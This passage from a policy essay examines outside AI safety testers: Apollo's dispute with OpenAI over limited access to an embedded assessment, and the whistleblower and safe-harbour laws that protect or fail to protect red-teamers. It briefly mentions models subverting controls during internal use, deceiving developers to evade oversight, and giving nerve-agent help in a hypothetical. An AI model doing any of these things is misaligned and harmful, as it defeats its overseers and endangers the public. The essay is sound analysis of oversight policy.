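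The lack of Slack access matters because someone who reads ordinary messages can come across a problem that nobody thought to mention. But years of internal messages also contain personal matters, legal advice and plans unrelated to safety. OpenAI could have offered a compromise, such as access to the channels where staff discuss the model under assessment.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said it was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Starting with a pilot is reasonable, particularly for a company that had reason to worry about leaks. The lack of standards is a weaker excuse, because Charnock and colleagues, Apollo and the AI Evaluator Forum had all published proposals in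 September, and Anthropic had agreed to broader terms with METR a month before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI could also have worked out roughly what its own employees can see without an industry standard.

### The dispute over Apollo's access

In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He added that OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision while talks continued (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

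The two statements may both be true. Meinke was talking about the full scope and Chen about the initial access, and OpenAI had said from the start that the assessment would have two stages. But for the first stage alone, OpenAI's announcement had offered several models and checkpoints, test results and monitoring systems. If Apollo is really getting one part of one model's training, it is getting less than OpenAI announced for that stage. Apollo could perhaps learn something about whether that part of training rewarded subversion, but it could not tell whether the model had attempted subversion during internal use or whether anyone would have noticed.

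Nightingale also argued in a memo that Apollo had too little access to assess the claims it was supposed to check. Apollo had said earlier that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo accepted the terms anyway, presumably because limited access seemed better than none and might lead to more.

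Apollo used its right to meta-transparency before it had any findings to report. This is probably the best time to use it, because OpenAI can still widen the access, whereas a complaint in the final report would only explain why the report was thin. The downside is that Apollo's staff have to keep working with people who have publicly accused Apollo's head of research of misrepresenting them. OpenAI had agreed that Apollo could explain the conditions of its work, but Chen's disappointment suggests that the company expected it to do so more sparingly. As of 5 December the two sides were still negotiating.

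## The law on outside testers who speak

Apollo could complain publicly about its access because its agreement with OpenAI let it describe the conditions of its work. A tester whose contract gives no such right needs a law that overrides the contract.

Suppose a California AI company pays a freelance chemist to red-team an unreleased model. The chemist signs an NDA that, like OpenAI's supplier terms, forbids disclosure without written approval. The model gives expert help in making a nerve agent, and the chemist reports this to the company. The company releases the model without fixing this and writes in the system card that outside experts found nothing of concern.

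American law gives the chemist some protection for telling a regulator but almost none for telling the press. European law can protect the chemist in both cases, but only if the chemist's work has a link to Europe and the company seems to have broken European law.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of the most powerful models. Its whistleblower rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Labor Code's *§ 1107* (2025). A developer may not punish a "covered employee" for warning the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger, or use a contract to prevent such a warning.

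The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The chemist does this kind of work but isn't an employee, so the protection doesn't apply. Legislators chose to exclude contractors, and a California Assembly committee analysis lists "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the changes to the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

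LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that organisations that supply evaluations have no protection either, and that California's general whistleblower law also covers only employees. It suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are really an employee. A chemist hired for a few weeks would be unlikely to succeed with that argument.

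Even for a covered employee, the danger must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A nerve agent might qualify, but a model that hides bookkeeping errors almost certainly would not.

The chemist could still report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services through a channel that SB 53 opens to the public. But most kinds of incident the law lists require that someone has already been harmed. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but deception in a test designed to bring it out is excluded. Much of what red-teamers find would therefore not count. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

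SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty is up to $1 million. The company's system card may well break this rule, which would help the chemist because some other protections apply only to people who report a violation of law.

### Federal exceptions to an NDA

One of these protections is in the federal trade-secret statute, part of the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter. Individuals, including contractors, aren't liable under trade-secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. According to Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*, a court first granted this immunity in 2018, to a dismissed manager who had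 shared her employer's secrets with her lawyer.

The chemist could therefore give the transcripts to California's attorney general as evidence that the system card was misleading. SB 53 doesn't protect the chemist, who is a contractor, but it would help by making the company's misleading statement illegal.

But the immunity covers only claims under trade-secret law. The company might still sue for breach of the NDA, and the chemist would have to convince a court that enforcing it would violate public policy. The immunity also doesn't stop the company from refusing to hire the chemist again. If the company had said nothing false, the chemist might have no violation to report, however dangerous the model was.

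Securities law deals with NDAs more directly. The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from telling SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies, and in 2023 the SEC fined one, Monolith Resources, for breaking it. It also protects people who aren't employees. In January 2024 the SEC fined J.P. Morgan's brokerage $18 million over agreements it had asked customers to sign.

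The rule would help the chemist if the company had also misled investors about the model. That claim is easier to make when a developer is selling shares to the public, as Anthropic was preparing to do in November 2026. But the rule protects only what the chemist tells the Commission, which regulates investments and has no special knowledge of chemical weapons.

### New York and the proposed federal law

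New York's general whistleblower law would suit the chemist better. LawAI notes that, unlike California's, it covers contractors and warnings about a serious public danger even when no law has been broken. It protects reports to a supervisor or a public body, and normally requires people to try raising the problem with their employer first, which the chemist has done. But a chemist working in California for a Californian company probably couldn't rely on it.

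New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has no whistleblower protection of its own. Legislators removed that protection from an earlier draft, along with annual outside audits. From 1 January 2027, the Act is due to require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. These new duties will still give testers more kinds of violations to report.

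The strongest American proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect current and former contractors who warn regulators, law enforcement, Congress or the company about a violation of federal law, or about a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger". They could not sign away this protection in a contract. A contractor who suffered retaliation could get the work back and receive double the lost pay.

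But the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the individual for work, so it covers the chemist but probably not Labenz, who tested GPT-4 unpaid, or METR's staff, whose salaries don't come from the companies they assess. If a METR employee went to Congress and OpenAI responded by cutting off METR's access, the bill would probably not help.

The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026 (Legisletter, *S. 1792*, 2026), although Senator Chuck Grassley's office lists 22 groups in favour in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI),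 which campaigns for such laws and reads the bill as preventing a company from enforcing an NDA against someone who has made a protected report.

### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) covers far more people. It applies to the self-employed, volunteers, job applicants and people who work for a company's contractors, whether or not they are paid. Koivula and Koch explain that the working relationship must have a link to EU law. A chemist in Berlin has that link even under an American contract, and so does a chemist in Chicago under an EU employment contract, but a chemist in Chicago under a Californian contract does not.

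The chemist must also have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken EU law or is very likely to. Since 2 August 2026, the directive has covered reports of violations of the EU's AI Act, under that act's *Article 87 Reporting of infringements and protection of reporting persons* (2024). Before then, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people who reported such violations were not automatically protected against retaliation, though a tester could sometimes rely on product safety or privacy law.

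The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so releasing a model known to give dangerous answers might be a violation, though a dangerous answer in itself is not. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. A tester of an internal-only model, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, might therefore have no protection.

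If the directive does apply, it overrides the NDA. The chemist doesn't breach any restriction on disclosure by reporting information they reasonably think is necessary to reveal the violation, even if it includes trade secrets. No contract can waive this right. The chemist can report to the company, a national authority or the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the AI Office's reporting tool for people who work with AI developers. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* adds that reports can be anonymous. However, only a few people may have tested a particular model for chemical weapons, so the company could probably guess who made the report.

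The directive also addresses testers' fear of not being invited back. The retaliation it forbids includes ending a contract for services early, causing loss of business and blacklisting someone across an industry. It also protects an organisation that the whistleblower works for. In court, the company must prove that it had another good reason for what it did. If a developer withdrew an assessor's access soon after one of the assessor's staff made a report, the assessor would have a plausible case. The case would be harder to win if the developer had never offered access to the next model, because the developer could cite cost, security or a preference for another assessor.

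Each member state applies the directive through its own law, and these laws vary. Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 report in which the European Commission found that several countries needed to improve their laws, including the protection against retaliation.

### Going to the press

The directive protects public disclosure in only a few situations. The chemist would be protected if they had first reported to an authority and it had not taken appropriate action in time, normally within three months. They could go public immediately if they reasonably believed that there was an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that the authority was colluding with the company. A nerve-agent recipe available to any subscriber would probably count as such a danger.

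None of the American laws or proposals described here protects someone who goes to a journalist. The chemist probably wouldn't be committing the federal crime of trade-secret theft, which requires an intent to benefit someone economically, but the company could sue. It might decide not to, because a lawsuit would draw attention to the fault. OpenAI does not appear to have sued the artists who leaked access to Sora. But a freelance chemist can't count on that, and defending a lawsuit could be ruinously expensive even if the chemist won.

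It makes sense to protect reports to regulators more strongly than leaks to the press, because an official can read the full transcript and keep the recipe secret, while a newspaper could publish too much by mistake. But reporting to a regulator works only if the regulator can act. LawAI points out that California's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law. If a chemist's report brought no action, the European rule would then allow the chemist to go public, while under the American rules the chemist would have to keep quiet or take the legal risk.

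### Duties to use outside evaluators

If the law required developers to use outside evaluators and publish what they found, an individual tester would have less to reveal. On this point, SB 53 requires only that a large developer describe its approach to using outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and, when it releases a new model, summarise how far they were involved. A developer that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so. If it redacts these documents, it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

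The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their most powerful models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. They report the results to the AI Office, but need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. But the AI Office can also demand access to a model and test it. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it has been able to do so since August 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

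A draft US federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Testers might then gain a federal audit system but lose the state rules whose violations they can report.

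Anthropic has drafted its own AI safety bill and was pitching it to members of Congress in October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under the proposal, developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company, and the government could block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

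Such a law would help outside testers mainly by giving them a legal right to work inside AI developers. METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, and under the law an unwelcome report would no longer put its whole position at risk, provided that the developer couldn't choose a friendlier evaluator instead. The waiting period would also give assessors more time than the days or weeks they usually get. But access alone wouldn't let testers publish what they found, so the public would benefit much less if the law let the company decide what to redact. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would be shaping the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic may indeed find such rules easier to afford than a small rival would, though they would also restrict Anthropic.

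### Safe harbours for researchers

A different approach is to protect people who test released models without a contract. Most developers' terms of use forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a researcher who tries can lose their account or face a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow normal rules for disclosing flaws. They also asked developers to protect researchers from account suspensions, for example by letting universities vet them or by giving those suspended an independent appeal.

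A year later, many of the same people proposed a system of coordinated disclosure in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). A researcher would fill in a standard report that included the steps to reproduce the flaw. A central body would pass it to every affected developer, since a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

Neither proposal would release the chemist from the NDA, but a safe harbour would let the chemist's colleagues, who had signed nothing, look for the same fault in the public model and report it.

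Developers can reasonably object that a researcher looking for nerve-agent recipes behaves like a terrorist looking for them. If a company must hesitate before suspending an account, some dangerous users will get more time. Vetting researchers in advance reduces this problem, but it favours people at well-known institutions, and a company that does its own vetting can turn away critics.

Security specialists have reason to worry about the number and quality of flaw reports. In January 2026 the lead developer of curl, the data-transfer program, stopped paying rewards for them because worthless AI-written reports were taking up too much of his team's time. The usual practice of publishing a flaw after a fixed period also fits AI models badly. Developers can normally fix a software bug completely, but they may only make a jailbreak harder to use, so publishing it could still give away a working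 attack.

The EU's code already contains a limited safe harbour. Signatories agree to give some independent evaluators free access to released models, and not to retaliate over their findings if the evaluators follow certain rules. A developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. OpenAI signed the code, but the supplier terms it published a few months later require its approval before publication and set no deadline for a decision. The code and the terms may apply to different evaluators, since OpenAI could argue that the code doesn't protect people it hires to test unreleased models.

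### Gag clauses in hospital software

American hospitals once had a similar problem with electronic health record systems. From 2009 the government spent tens of billions of dollars encouraging doctors and hospitals to buy them. A confusing screen could lead a doctor to order the wrong dose, and often the clearest way to warn other hospitals was to show them a picture of it, but many contracts treated the screens as confidential. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, a body that advised the government, warned that such clauses were keeping safety information from spreading. In 2015 Politico obtained 11 contracts covering six big suppliers and found that all but one had a clause that could keep large amounts of information from the public. The suppliers replied that the clauses protected their intellectual property and that they rarely invoked them.

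Congress banned these restrictions in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The detailed federal rule came out in 2020, and suppliers had to comply from April 2021. They may not stop anyone from discussing the usability or security of their certified software, or users' experiences with it. They also had to tell customers that they would not enforce old clauses that broke the rule. A supplier that disobeys can lose its certification, and hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts in their government payments.

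Under the rule, anyone may give a government agency or a recognised patient-safety organisation any information about a hazard, including trade secrets. But suppliers can impose some limits on what customers disclose to the public, such as restricting screenshots to those needed to make the point.

Hospitals can now share evidence that they once had to keep to themselves, but it is hard to show that this has made patients safer. The right to speak also doesn't help people who never see the fault. In 2022 the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs reported that a new record system had sent more than 11,000 medical orders to a queue that staff didn't know existed, and that patients had been harmed. Doctors couldn't have warned anyone about the queue, and it took an investigator with access to the department's records to uncover the problem.

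The comparison works best for AI companies' business customers. A firm that has built a product on a model depends on its supplier much as a hospital depends on the supplier of its record system, and neither should need the supplier's permission to describe a dangerous fault. The comparison is weaker for hired testers, because the hospital rule lets suppliers silence their own contractors and keep what people learn in pre-release testing confidential until the product is on sale. But neither exception applies when someone reports a hazard to a government agency. Under an equivalent rule for AI, the chemist could have handed over the transcripts without first having to show that the company had broken a law.

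AI also needs more secrecy in some cases, because a nerve-agent recipe is dangerous to publish, unlike a screenshot of a badly designed dosage form. The hospital rule's distinction between telling agencies and telling the public would suit this well. Its enforcement would be harder to copy, because American AI developers don't generally need a federal certificate to sell their models. Congress would have to find another penalty that they would take as seriously as hospital suppliers take losing their certificates.
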